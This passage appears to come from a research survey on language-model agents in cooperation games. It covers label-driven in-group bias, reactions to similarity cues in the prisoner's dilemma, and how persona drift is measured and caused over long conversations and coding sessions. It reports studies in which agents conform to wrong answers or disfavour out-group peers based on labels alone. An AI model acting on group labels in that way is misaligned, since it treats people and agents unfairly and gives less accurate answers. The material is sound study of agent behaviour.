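To reach agreement, agents must also take one another's views seriously, and labels affect how much they do. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models questions with one correct answer and showed them the same wrong answer from seven peers. When the peers had no group labels, the models switched to the wrong answer 13.3% of the time. The table shows how often they switched when the peers had labels.

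| Groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue and Green | 16.4% | 4.2% |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Model families | 16.4% | 6.9% |

When the labels were arbitrary colours, distrust of outsiders had a larger effect than trust in members. Ignoring outsiders helped here because the outsiders were wrong, but the models were responding to the label rather than the answer. In an election, where everyone must settle on one name, the same habit would slow agreement. Del Giudice and colleagues found that agents gave more weight to votes from peers with the same visible label.

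A correct answer from an outsider made models more likely to conform to their own group's wrong answer. When seven group members were wrong and one outsider was right, conformity rose to 21.4%, averaged over the three kinds of group. When Soffer and colleagues told the models to reason before answering, most of these effects shrank and were no longer statistically significant. Small effects remained for the colour groups, where models followed a wrong majority of members 8.0% of the time and a wrong majority of outsiders 4.8% of the time.

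Assigning personas might unintentionally create groups. *Truth or Tribe* (2026) treats agents with similar personas as an in-group. Soffer and colleagues cite it as finding that agents adopt wrong answers more often when the source is similar to them.

### Being told that the other player is similar

Similarity can affect cooperation far more than a colour label does, because it may indicate what the other player will choose. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The researchers then told each model how similar it and the other player were, from 0% to 100%.

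Six models always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at a score of 100%, and most of the change came before the score reached 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never cooperated at a score of 100%.

A selfish player could have a reason to cooperate here if it thinks the other player is likely to make the same choice. Suppose it expects the other to match its choice with probability *b* and to defect otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating earns 3*b* on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperation is better when *b* is above one third. If it expects the other to make the opposite choice whenever they don't match, defecting earns *b* + 5(1 − *b*) on average, and cooperation is better only when *b* is above five sevenths, or about 71%. Kundu and colleagues found models reasoning in both ways,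 though the first was more common.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists accept it, because a player's own choice is evidence about what a near-copy will do. Causal decision theorists reply that the choice does not cause the other player's choice, so defecting still earns more.

The models' written reasoning usually referred to their own gain and seldom to the welfare of the pair, so their response to similarity scores looks more like a change in beliefs than loyalty to a group. But some models responded even when the score carried no information. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 27B sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Similarity signals worked much less well in a public goods game with more than two players.

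*The AI in the Mirror* (2025) used a plainer cue in a repeated public goods game, telling models that they were playing either against themselves or against "another AI agent". Contributions differed between the two conditions. Telling models that they are playing against themselves gives the players a shared name and also hints that the others will think alike, so the difference could come from either.

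### Humans as the other group

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, tested whether agents that favour their own group would disadvantage humans. They had 64 agents in two groups choose among 13 ways of dividing points, each of which helped one recipient at the other's expense. The agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of agents, but not when the prompt said that the other group was entirely human.

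Wang and colleagues attribute this to a norm of treating people well that overrides the models' usual bias. Soffer and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. Models in their study did not significantly discount a human majority, although they followed an AI majority more often than an unlabelled one. Wang and colleagues also report that favouritism can return when agents doubt that the other side is human.

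The allocators in this experiment could not keep any points. Chen's results suggest that such a task exaggerates the effect of a label, so the bias between groups of agents might be smaller if allocators had to give up their own points. It is also unknown whether agents would remain even-handed towards people if being fair left them with fewer points.

### "You are a member of this community"

All these labels divide agents into groups. With an inclusive role, every agent would instead be told that it belongs to the same community. No study appears to have tested such a role directly while keeping the payoffs and the stated goal unchanged.

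Some experiments come close to testing group membership on its own. Rehm's note about duty to the community made agents much more willing to give up their place at the lake, but it also described what a good member should do. In *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), half the players in a public goods game read that it was the "Teamwork Game" and the other half the "Taxation Game". Those names describe the activity, not who belongs. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) found that agents cooperated most when they played repeatedly within a group that was also competing with other groups. That is evidence about repeated play and rivalry, which is absent when the community includes everyone.

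A direct test could use a public goods game with players from two labelled groups. Some would read only their group label, some would also read "You are all members of this community", and some would read neither. The last condition is needed because Del Giudice and colleagues' results suggest that removing the labels alone could increase cooperation. If the community line changes behaviour directly, it should raise contributions in the first round. If Chen is right that agents copy what they see, the line should have little effect at first and matter later only if early contributions are generous.

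## Persona drift: how it is measured and what causes it

Most of the results so far come from single choices or fairly short games. Longer interactions leave more room for persona drift, a term researchers use for changes in opposite directions.

Suppose an agent in the fishing game has the role of steward. If it argues with a trader for fifty rounds and ends up reasoning like one, it has drifted from its assigned role. If it stops speaking as a steward and answers as a helpful AI, it has reverted to the default assistant. An agent without a role can also drift away from the default. For example, a chatbot may begin to speak as the user's devoted companion after a long and emotional conversation.

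Persona drift is scored against the character the agent is supposed to play. "I'm an AI and don't have a favourite book" is a failure if that character is a vampire, but correct if it is the default assistant. Two drift scores are comparable only if they measure distance from the same character.

### Ways to measure it

To measure persona drift, researchers question a copy of the agent about its role. They save the transcript at some point, add a probe question, record the answer and discard the copy, while the original conversation continues without the question. If they instead asked the agent itself every few turns, the questions would become part of the conversation and might remind it of its role.

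A short program can check some answers. If the role requires French, for instance, the program estimates how likely the reply is to be in French. For less definite roles, Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, compare answers to the same question before the conversation and at turn *t*. A separate model turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The drift at turn *t* is

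1 − cos(embedding of the first answer, embedding of the answer at turn *t*).

The cosine is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, if an answer's list had only two numbers and changed from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the cosine would be (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96 and the drift would be 0.04.

This score measures how far an answer has moved, but not in which direction or whether it should have. Luo and Laban had agents play clients seeking advice and probed them about their concerns, emotions and motivations. A client who felt less anxious after a helpful conversation would count as having drifted.

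A second language model can also grade the agent's replies. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues had seven models play eight fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. A judge model rated each reply from 1 to 5 for knowledge, style and staying in character. Its ratings agreed fairly well with a human reader's.

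Researchers can also track the internal activity of an open-weight model, as described below. In a game, they can look at what the agent does. A steward that catches 10 tons a month in spring and 15 in autumn may have drifted, or may be responding to a greedy neighbour. To tell the difference, researchers would need to put an agent with no role in the same position and see how much its catch changed.

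### A role kept in words and lost in deeds

A steward could declare its responsibility for the lake in every round while raising its catch from 10 tons to 20. Probe questions would detect no drift, although the role had stopped affecting its choices. If a steward instead stopped mentioning its role but kept catching 10 tons, a judge of style would conclude that it had lost the role, even though it posed no greater threat to the fish.

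*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) reports something like the first case. Five models played students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and each student talked with a friend about the school day for nine turns. After every three turns, a copy of the student filled in a symptom questionnaire, and three of the five models, acting as observers, rated the latest part of the conversation without knowing the assigned persona. Both scales ran from 0 to 36. Among students assigned strong symptoms, the self-reported score changed by 0.1 points over the conversation, while the observers' score fell by 4.0.

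The same group had found this split in an earlier experiment with seven models and 18 turns. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues report that observers' ratings of the strong personas fell by 3.5 points on average. The drops ranged from 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 5.5 points for GPT 5.1.

The students may have kept their personas while the conversation moved on to subjects in which attention and organisation didn't come up, leaving the observers little to rate. In a scripted version, where the student had to answer set questions about lectures, group work and homework, the observers' score fell by only 0.1 points, so the models could still act the part at turn nine if the conversation called for it. Similarly, a steward that says nothing about conservation may not have faced a choice that required any.

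Self-reports can also be misleading from the start. In a separate test, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues told models only "You are a student" and had them describe a school day. The models gave themselves an average score of 18.2, about the same as models assigned a student persona with moderate symptoms, but observers gave them 4.4. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) likewise found that persona prompts made models' self-descriptions more stable without reliably changing their behaviour.

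Using a model as the judge may not solve this problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared what models said about themselves with ratings of their behaviour. On one trait related to helpfulness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Researchers who relied on model judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

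### Does the prompt fade?

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, the best-known early study of drift, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French" or an instruction to be very happy. At each round, they replaced the partner's latest message with a probe question and scored the answer with a program. Across 200 conversations, the now long-obsolete LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own prompt less and less as the rounds went on. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

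Li and colleagues suspected that the model was attending less to its prompt. To produce each new token, a language model spreads a fixed amount of attention over all earlier tokens. If it spread this attention evenly, a role prompt of 100 tokens would receive 10% of it in a transcript of 1,000 tokens and 1% in a transcript of 10,000.

Measurements in a smaller LLaMA model only partly matched this. The prompt's share of attention fell, but it stayed almost level while the agent was replying and dropped sharply between turns. If length alone were responsible, the share should have fallen smoothly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they saw fading attention and drift occur together, which does not show that one caused the other. However, they found that artificially increasing attention to the prompt helped the model keep following it.

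Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, isolated the effect more cleanly by giving open models two different prompts followed by the same text, so that any remaining difference in a model's internal state had to come from the prompt. Beyond the first layers of trained models, this difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t*^(−α), where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt and α was between about 0.55 and 0.7. At an α of 0.6, making the text ten times as long cuts the difference to about a quarter. In models at an early stage of training, offsetting the loss of attention stopped the decline. Xiang also warns that attention is a poor measure of influence, because models often direct a lot of it to tokens that carry little information.

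The text in Xiang's experiment was unrelated to the prompts and at most about 2,000 tokens long. In a game, however, the agent's own moves become part of the transcript, so a steward can see its fifty months of restraint, or its lapses. A record of restraint may sustain the role even if the original role line hardly affects the agent any more.

### What moves a model away from its default

*The Assistant Axis* measures drift from the default character inside the model. The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions under each prompt, for 1,200 replies per role. They kept the replies in which the model played the role and averaged its internal activity over them. They also averaged it over replies the model gave as itself. The axis is this default average minus the average across all the roles.

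In the three models tested, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, roles such as reviewer and consultant lay near the default end of the axis, while roles such as bard and ghost lay far from it. Artificially moving a model's activity along the axis changed its behaviour. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it normally said Alibaba had developed it. When the researchers pushed its activity away from the default end, it said it was born in São Paulo.

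The researchers then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models near their default, while emotional confessions and demands to describe their inner experience moved them away from it.

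The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in a model's position after each reply. This suggests that the current request matters more than the length of the transcript. The evidence is not conclusive, because users' messages also change as a conversation develops. For example, a person may confide in a chatbot only after several turns.

To limit the drift, the researchers set a minimum position on the axis and raised the model's activity to that minimum whenever it fell below. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts designed to lure the model into a harmful persona, with no overall loss on tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and emotional intelligence.

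This method keeps a model near its default persona, so it suits a chatbot that is becoming a user's only confidant. It may not help an agent stay in an assigned role, and it might interfere with a role far from the default. In one example, Qwen was told to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. With the limit in place, it still accepted the role but suggested ethical alternatives or refused the requests. A simulated "ruthless trader" might become similarly mild, though nobody seems to have tested this.

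### Long coding sessions

Working agents have much longer interactions than 15 turns. When a transcript gets too long for the model, the software usually compacts it, replacing older text with a summary. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that compaction did not reliably return a drifted agent to its default.

The main test used a real session in which an agent running on Claude took 9,643 steps and had its context compacted six times. The researchers copied the transcript at 12 points and gave the copies to 23 models from ten organisations, along with probes such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" A judge model gave a reply 3 points if it kept the usual assistant manner, for example by denying any preferences, and 0 if it had fully drifted. As a control, the models answered the same probes after reading meaningless filler of the same length.

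Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, averaged 2.23 after the filler and 1.40 after the real session, a gap of 0.83 points. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.3. Neither a model's developer nor whether it was built for reasoning predicted the size of the gap.

This drift was mostly a change in manner. A drifted model chose and praised Python but answered almost as usual when asked who it was. All the models were reading a session by Claude, so the others may have been imitating Claude's style. The test didn't measure how far they would drift over a long session of their own.

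Ding and colleagues then repeated the measurement on 57 sessions, this time mainly with Claude Sonnet 5. Across 169 compactions, the gap changed by an average of only −0.03 points. It was already present a tenth of the way through a session and shrank slightly after that. Shuffled transcripts and transcripts from unrelated sessions produced gaps of about the same size. The word "drift" is therefore slightly misleading, since the models apparently changed their manner soon after they began reading a working session. Compaction may have had little effect because the model was still reading about the same kind of work afterwards.

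The size of the effect is uncertain. Sonnet 5's average gap was 0.17 points on the main judge's scores, but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judges. Differences between models were more robust. Among models tested in September 2026, the gap on the main judge's scores was 1.20 for Claude Opus 5, 0.16 for Claude Fable 5.1 and close to zero for GPT-6.

Ding and colleagues could restore the model's usual manner by inserting a short exchange, which they call an anchor. In it, they reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, then showed it a terse reply to a programming request. The table shows Claude Sonnet 5's average scores in ten of the sessions.

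| Text inserted | Score out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| An exchange of the same form about unrelated matters | 1.90 to 2.16 |
| The anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the demonstration | 2.99 |

The anchor works partly because any orderly interruption helps. It also nearly tells the model how to answer the test questions, since a model that has just read that it has no aesthetic preferences will naturally decline to name its favourite kind of code. A fairer test used formatting instructions that the anchor did not mention. Sonnet 5 followed them 82% of the time with nothing inserted, 90% with the anchor and 89% with an unrelated exchange.

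The sessions also show that an agent's manner can change without making it worse at its job. When three models continued a coding task, they made more accurate tool calls after reading the session than after reading a different one of the same length. Ding and colleagues attribute this to the files and error messages in the transcript, which the models needed to continue the task.

### Back to the default

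Ding and colleagues wanted to restore the default assistant, but most role-playing agents need to avoid reverting to it. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models played their fictional characters less faithfully as the dialogue went on, and that the models' measured personality traits moved from the character's towards those of the same model with no role. The models also became more likely to refuse harmful requests, as they would without a role. The transcripts fitted easily within the models' context limits, so the models still had the full role prompt.

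Models drifted from their characters faster when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when they asked about the character's life. Similarly, when Qwen played an information broker in *The Assistant Axis*, its activity returned to the default range after several requests for practical explanations, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Most games with language agents resemble these practical requests, because the agent has to read some numbers and choose an action. If the same drift occurs in games, an agent would lose its role faster in an ordinary game than in a conversation about the role.

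### When the prompt goes missing

In February 2026, a personal agent called Paul told its user that it could not send messages on Discord, even though the user was reading its replies there. It also spoke of Paul as somebody else. Paul ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and had been receiving "heartbeats", automatic messages that prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated the incident in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*.

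The failure came from the software, which supplied the persona when a session began but left it out when the session resumed. The agent could still see its old conversations as Paul, but its system prompt no longer included the instruction to be Paul. Repeated heartbeats were the first suspected cause, but in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a replay of the original conversation, the agent never failed in this way.

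Fraile Navarro then reproduced the fault deliberately. None of 20 sessions failed when the software supplied the persona on every turn. When it supplied the persona only at the start and heartbeats followed, 37 of 40 failed, and failures were as common after one heartbeat as after fifteen. When 20 agents first talked with a person and the conversation referred often to the persona, none of them treated Paul as somebody else after the prompt disappeared. Restoring the persona corrected the fault in all ten agents tested.

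Unlike the students with ADHD, some of the affected agents resumed a normal conversation after the user corrected them and showed the change only when asked about themselves. When asked "who am I talking to right now?", only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, and the others identified themselves as Claude. Among agents whose prompt had stayed in place, all 17 answered as Paul. These figures come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro revised after raters disagreed. The original scheme gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

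Fraile Navarro interprets this as a return to the model's trained default. But the agents still had the system prompt from Claude Code, a programming tool with its own assistant identity, so they may have been following that prompt. Repeating the test without any system prompt would distinguish between the two explanations. The study covers one model and one set of software, although users of similar tools have reported the same fault.

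### Weighing the causes

A missing prompt is the easiest cause of drift to confirm, because a developer can log exactly what the model receives. It also needs to be ruled out first, because if an agent didn't receive its role on later turns, its behavior on those turns can't show whether long conversations weaken roles.

Fading attention probably contributes to drift, and Xiang's experiment is good evidence that a prompt's direct influence shrinks as the text grows. But fading attention cannot explain why equally long conversations have different effects. The filler in *ContextEcho* was as long as the real session, and the scripted students talked for as many turns as the unscripted ones, so the different effects came from the content of the text.

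Luo and Laban have further evidence that the context competes with the role. In one experiment, they kept the role prompt the same and only labelled each earlier message as the agent's own or its partner's. Drift fell in all three models they tested, and human checkers no longer found agents echoing their partners. So at least some drift occurs because an agent confuses its partner's words with its own. This could matter a good deal in games between copies of the same model, whose messages may look very alike.

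It is harder to show that a model's trained default pulls it out of a role. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes the view that a model left without a human partner settles into the character that its training reinforced most. But the default is just how the model behaves without a role, so it will move toward the default when a role fades for any reason. The fictional characters that turned back into ordinary assistants may have been pulled toward the default, or their roles may have faded for another reason.

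Researchers can look for a pull towards the default persona, separate from the fading of the prompt, by restating the role throughout a conversation and seeing whether the agent still reverts. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) repeated the full persona during conversations, which slowed drift by 35% to 38% but did not stop it. A faded prompt is therefore probably not the only cause, though the remaining drift could come from the surrounding conversation as easily as from training. Any pull towards the default must also be fairly weak, since a few turns of emotional conversation moved all three models in *The Assistant Axis* away from it.

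## Whether drift erodes cooperation in long interactions

If agents gradually lose their roles, cooperation might be expected to fall in a long game. That argument has three premises:

1. The role makes the agent cooperate more than it would without one.
2. The agent follows its role less closely as the interaction goes on.
3. The extra cooperation lasts only as long as the agent follows the role.

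If all three premises hold, cooperation declines towards the level the agent would show without a role. No study appears to have tested the whole argument by giving agents strong personas and following them through hundreds of rounds, but there is evidence on each premise.

Drifting out of a role can reduce cooperation only if the role had raised it, and many roles do not. Removing the title "king" hardly changed what two models took from a shared pool. A role can add little cooperation to a model that nearly always cooperates by default, so little would be lost through drift. Selfish roles usually lower cooperation, so an agent that drifts out of one should cooperate more.

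### What drift alone would do

Suppose an agent cooperates in a share *R* of rounds when it follows its role fully and a share *D* when it has no role. If a constant fraction *k* of the remaining gap disappears in each round, then after *t* rounds its cooperation rate is

*D* + (*R* − *D*) × (1 − *k*)^*t*.

The table uses invented numbers. The default rate is 60%, the cooperative role starts at 90%, the selfish role starts at 10%, and 2% of the gap disappears per round.

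| Rounds played | Cooperative role | Selfish role | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 85% | 19% | 52% |
| 50 | 71% | 42% | 56% |
| 100 | 64% | 53% | 59% |
| 500 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The agents with the cooperative role cooperate less as they drift, but a population with equal numbers of both kinds cooperates more. In the long run, only the default rate of cooperation matters. If it were 95%, even the agents with the cooperative role would cooperate more as they drifted.

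Some models may well have a default that high. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), Falcon, Gemma and Qwen models cooperated at high rates throughout a repeated game, and a Llama model stayed above the human rate for most of it. A Phi model cooperated least, and its rate fluctuated more.

Real drift need not follow this curve. When Leins and colleagues had models play students with ADHD, observers' ratings of the symptoms fell by about 8 points between the first two checks and by about 2.4 points per check after that. In the long coding sessions described earlier, most of the change happened in the first tenth of the session. If a role faded that quickly in a game, cooperation would drop early and then stay level, and a researcher looking only at later rounds would see no decline.

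### Short games and long sessions

Most experiments are too short to show a gradual decline in cooperation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *The Memory Curse* that earlier studies of repeated games typically ran no more than ten rounds. The public goods game in *The Power of Stories* (2025) lasts five. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) and *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) both give agents fixed cooperative or selfish personalities for ten rounds. By contrast, researchers have measured drift over 14 replies by a simulated student, more than 100 rounds of dialogue with fictional characters, and a coding session of 9,643 steps.

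With the invented numbers above, the cooperation rate under a cooperative role falls by less than 6 percentage points in ten rounds. *When Numbers Start Talking* runs 20 repeated games for each combination of personality pairing and communication type, which gives 40 decisions per round when both players are assigned the cooperative personality. With so few decisions, the cooperation rate in any one combination could easily change by 6 points through chance.

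The format of the agent's memory also matters. In a conversation, the transcript fills up with the agent's own replies and its partner's. The software that Huynh and colleagues used instead writes a new prompt for every round, containing the rules, the personality and a record of past moves. That record is still short after ten rounds, so it adds little text that could weaken the role's influence.

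| Study | Persona | Rounds | What the agent sees of the past | Cooperation over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huynh and colleagues | Cooperative or selfish | 10 | All moves, in a new prompt each round | Fell during the public goods game |
| Leon and colleagues | 20 characters | 15 | All dialogue and moves | Constant in most games with two of the four models |
| Huynh | None | 10 | All contributions | Fairly steady in some models, with a sharp last-round drop in one |
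| Liu and colleagues | None | 500 | Between 0 and 80 past rounds | Usually lower when agents saw more of the past |

None of the long games in the table used personas. *Dynamic Personality in LLM Agents* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracked agents whose personalities changed during a prisoner's dilemma, but it is not evidence about drift because the researchers changed the personalities deliberately, in response to payoffs.

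### Cooperation can fall without drift

Cooperation declined in the public goods game of Huynh and colleagues, roughly as the argument predicts. Three agents, running on Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o or Mistral Large, each chose whether to contribute 10 points to a pool. They contributed about 40% to 60% of the time at first and much less by the end. The published curves combine agents with cooperative and selfish personalities, but selfish agents contributed in at most about 2% of decisions, so most of the decline probably came from the cooperative agents.

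Drift is still an unlikely explanation, since every prompt restated the personality. The agents also knew which round was last. A cooperative agent might reasonably stop contributing when others free-ride, and in the cooperative groups, some agents kept their points late in the game while others went on contributing.

Two other studies found changes in cooperation that drift could not have caused. Willis and colleagues had models write their strategies as code in advance, so a role could not fade during play. In a game with a shared resource, Claude's selfish strategies still became more cooperative than its collective ones in later rounds. They suggest that the selfish strategies depleted the resource early and then had to let it recover.

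In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, hundreds of agents played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. Each agent saw only the previous round, so its prompt did not grow as the game went on. Cooperation still fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people in the original experiment. Telling agents that they were high school students, or giving them a gender, made no significant difference.

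A falling curve is therefore weak evidence that agents are losing their roles, unless agents that never had a role show no such fall.

### Do agents adapt at all?

If agents repeat one move, their partners' behaviour cannot sustain or undermine cooperation. Huynh's collective-risk game tests this with five models without personas. Six players each start with 40 units and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses its target of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everyone's savings. Each player's equal share of the target is 2 units per round, or 20 in total.

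Four of the models contributed about 20 units whether the risk of catastrophe was 10% or 100%, but they did respond to other players. When Huynh paired them with scripted partners, the partners' behaviour explained 69% to 92% of the variation in their contributions, and the level of risk explained almost none.

Their responses were not always sensible. Qwen3-235B contributed more when its partners gave nothing, even though the group could not reach the target that way. With copies of itself, it usually paid its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2% of games. Qwen was apparently reacting to the end of the game, like the kings who emptied the pool in the final month. Researchers who compared only the first and last rounds could mistake this for drift.

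### Reciprocity can protect cooperation or destroy it

Two agents that have cooperated for 20 rounds may no longer need their roles to keep cooperating. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, an agent that defects gains 2 points once, but loses at least 2 in every later round if its partner then defects for the rest of the game. Even a selfish agent therefore has reason to continue cooperating. Chen's agents might continue for a different reason, because they increasingly copied the behaviour they saw in their group.

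Whether prompting a model to think about the long run sustains cooperation depends on its partner. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models given such a prompt kept cooperating at a high and stable rate with generous partners, but cooperation with extortionate partners, which try to gain at the agent's expense, collapsed with or without the prompt.

Reciprocity can also turn a small lapse into a permanent breakdown. Suppose, for illustration, that two players each defect by accident in 1% of rounds and that neither ever forgives a defection. After 100 rounds, only 13% of pairs would still be cooperating. Even a slightly faded role could therefore end cooperation, because a single defection would be enough.

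Liu and colleagues found something similar in 500-round games. They tested seven open models in four games and varied how many past rounds the agents could see. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they saw a longer history. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 21% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above.

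Liu and colleagues tested whether the length or the content of the history had reduced cooperation in a trust game. They kept 80 rounds visible but replaced 78 of them with invented records of mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models tested. The decline therefore came mainly from the content of the history rather than its length.

These agents had no assigned role, so the same decline could happen to a group of stewards that never drifted from theirs. But a strong role might prevent it. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from a public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, training raised its cooperation in that game from 50% to nearly 100%. Cooperation also rose in three games that were not part of the training. This suggests that a stable disposition can withstand a long record of defection. However, training changes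 the model itself, and a line in a prompt may have less effect.

Reasoning alone did not keep models cooperating. In one game with 80 past rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated when it gave only its decision, but cooperated 7% of the time when it had to reason first. Liu and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives a model more room to list past defections and use them to justify retaliation.

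### Where long conversations settle

Drift in tone need not affect choices: the coding agents in the previous section changed their manner and still made accurate tool calls.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* examines where long conversations between models end up. In the main experiment, two agents argued opposite sides of a controversial topic for 20 turns. The researchers turned each reply into an embedding, the list of numbers used earlier to compare meanings. When both agents ran on the same model, their replies moved towards a region characteristic of that model, which the paper calls an attractor. This also happened when neither agent had an assigned side.

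When two different models debated, Claude Haiku pulled its partners strongly towards its own style, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. A steward's drift might therefore depend on which model its partner runs on, and a steward and a trader running on the same model could come to sound alike. However, the study measured text, not decisions with payoffs, so two agents that sound alike may still choose differently.

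*Attractor States* cites Baltaji and colleagues as observing in 2024 that personas in groups of agents became less stable when the instructions encouraged debate. This is surprising, since having to defend a position might be expected to make an agent hold on to it more firmly.

### What reminders preserve

If drift does reduce cooperation, the obvious remedy is to remind agents of their roles. In September 2026, Leins and colleagues compared several kinds of reminder in 1,200 conversations between a simulated student with ADHD and a friend. The simulated students ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models, and each gave 14 replies. After every two of the student's replies, four models rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54.

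Some students received reminders on a fixed schedule. Others received one only when their score had moved more than about 4 points from its first value. The reminder was either the full persona, two sentences telling the model to remember its persona, or a new instruction from a monitoring model based on which symptoms were missing.

| Reminder | Timing | Average final score | Reduction in the rate of drift |
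|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 | |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | When the score moved | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | When the score moved | 12.9 | 38% |
| Tailored instruction | When the score moved | 18.9 | 87% |

Average scores began between 26 and 28, so every group drifted. Waiting for signs of drift was no better overall than following a schedule. The full persona worked somewhat better than the short reminder, but its effect wore off quickly. On the fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points between checks when the student had received the full persona and fell by an average of 5.2 when it had not.

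The tailored instruction worked best, but it also came close to telling the model how to score well, because the monitor saw the individual ratings. In the fishing game, this would be like telling a steward that it had caught too much and should take 10 tons next month. That would probably help preserve the fish stock, but it would show that the agent obeys instructions about its catch, not that it has kept its role.

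Reminding an agent of its role also preserves whatever the role contains, which may not be cooperative. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), three agents played five-round social dilemmas, with a conversation before each choice. The basic system prompt began "You are a competitive game player". The agents answered a personality questionnaire before and after the game.

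When Llama-3.3-70B played with one benevolent and one malicious agent, its agreeableness score fell by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers repeated the system prompt at every turn, the score fell by 0.46. They conclude that repeating the prompt can make the problem worse. But the prompt reminds the model that it is competitive, so the larger drop may mean that the model is following its role more closely.

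Chang and colleagues got better results by also reminding each model of traits it had shown before the game, with statements such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." Llama's agreeableness then fell by only 0.06. But the statements came from the same collection as the questionnaire, so the reminders gave the models some of the answers. The published comparison covers questionnaire scores, not the agents' moves, so it cannot show whether they cooperated more.

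### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment could use the five-player public goods game described earlier, with 20 tokens per player in each round. Agents would play as stewards, as traders or without a role, with the same payoffs and stated goal. Each game should last 500 rounds, and the experimenter should tell agents in the prompt after each round that another is very likely, so that they don't prepare for a final round. At least some of the models should contribute a middling amount without a role, so that the steward role can raise contributions and the trader role can lower them.

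In half of the games, the agent would play with four scripted partners who each contribute 10 tokens every round whatever the agent does, so a change in its contributions could not be a response to a change in theirs. In the other half, all five players would be agents with the same role, to test whether reciprocity protects cooperation or magnifies lapses.

Each kind of game would come in four versions:

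- The role appears once, before a transcript that grows throughout the game.
- The role also appears again before every choice.
- An unrelated sentence of the same length appears before every choice, because any interruption may have an effect.
- The role appears once and the agent sees only the last two rounds, so the transcript stays short.

The central test would swap roles on the same transcript. After 1, 10, 50, 100 and 500 rounds, the researchers would make three copies of a game, assign the agent the steward role in one, the trader role in another and no role in the third, and record its next contribution in each. Since the copies share a history, any consistent difference between them must come from the role.

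Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steward copy contributes 15 tokens after the first round and the trader copy 5. If they contribute 8 and 7 after 500 rounds, the gap has shrunk from 10 tokens to 1, and the role has lost nearly all its influence. If they instead contribute 11 and 1, cooperation has fallen, but the gap is still 10 tokens, so the role matters as much as it did at the start.

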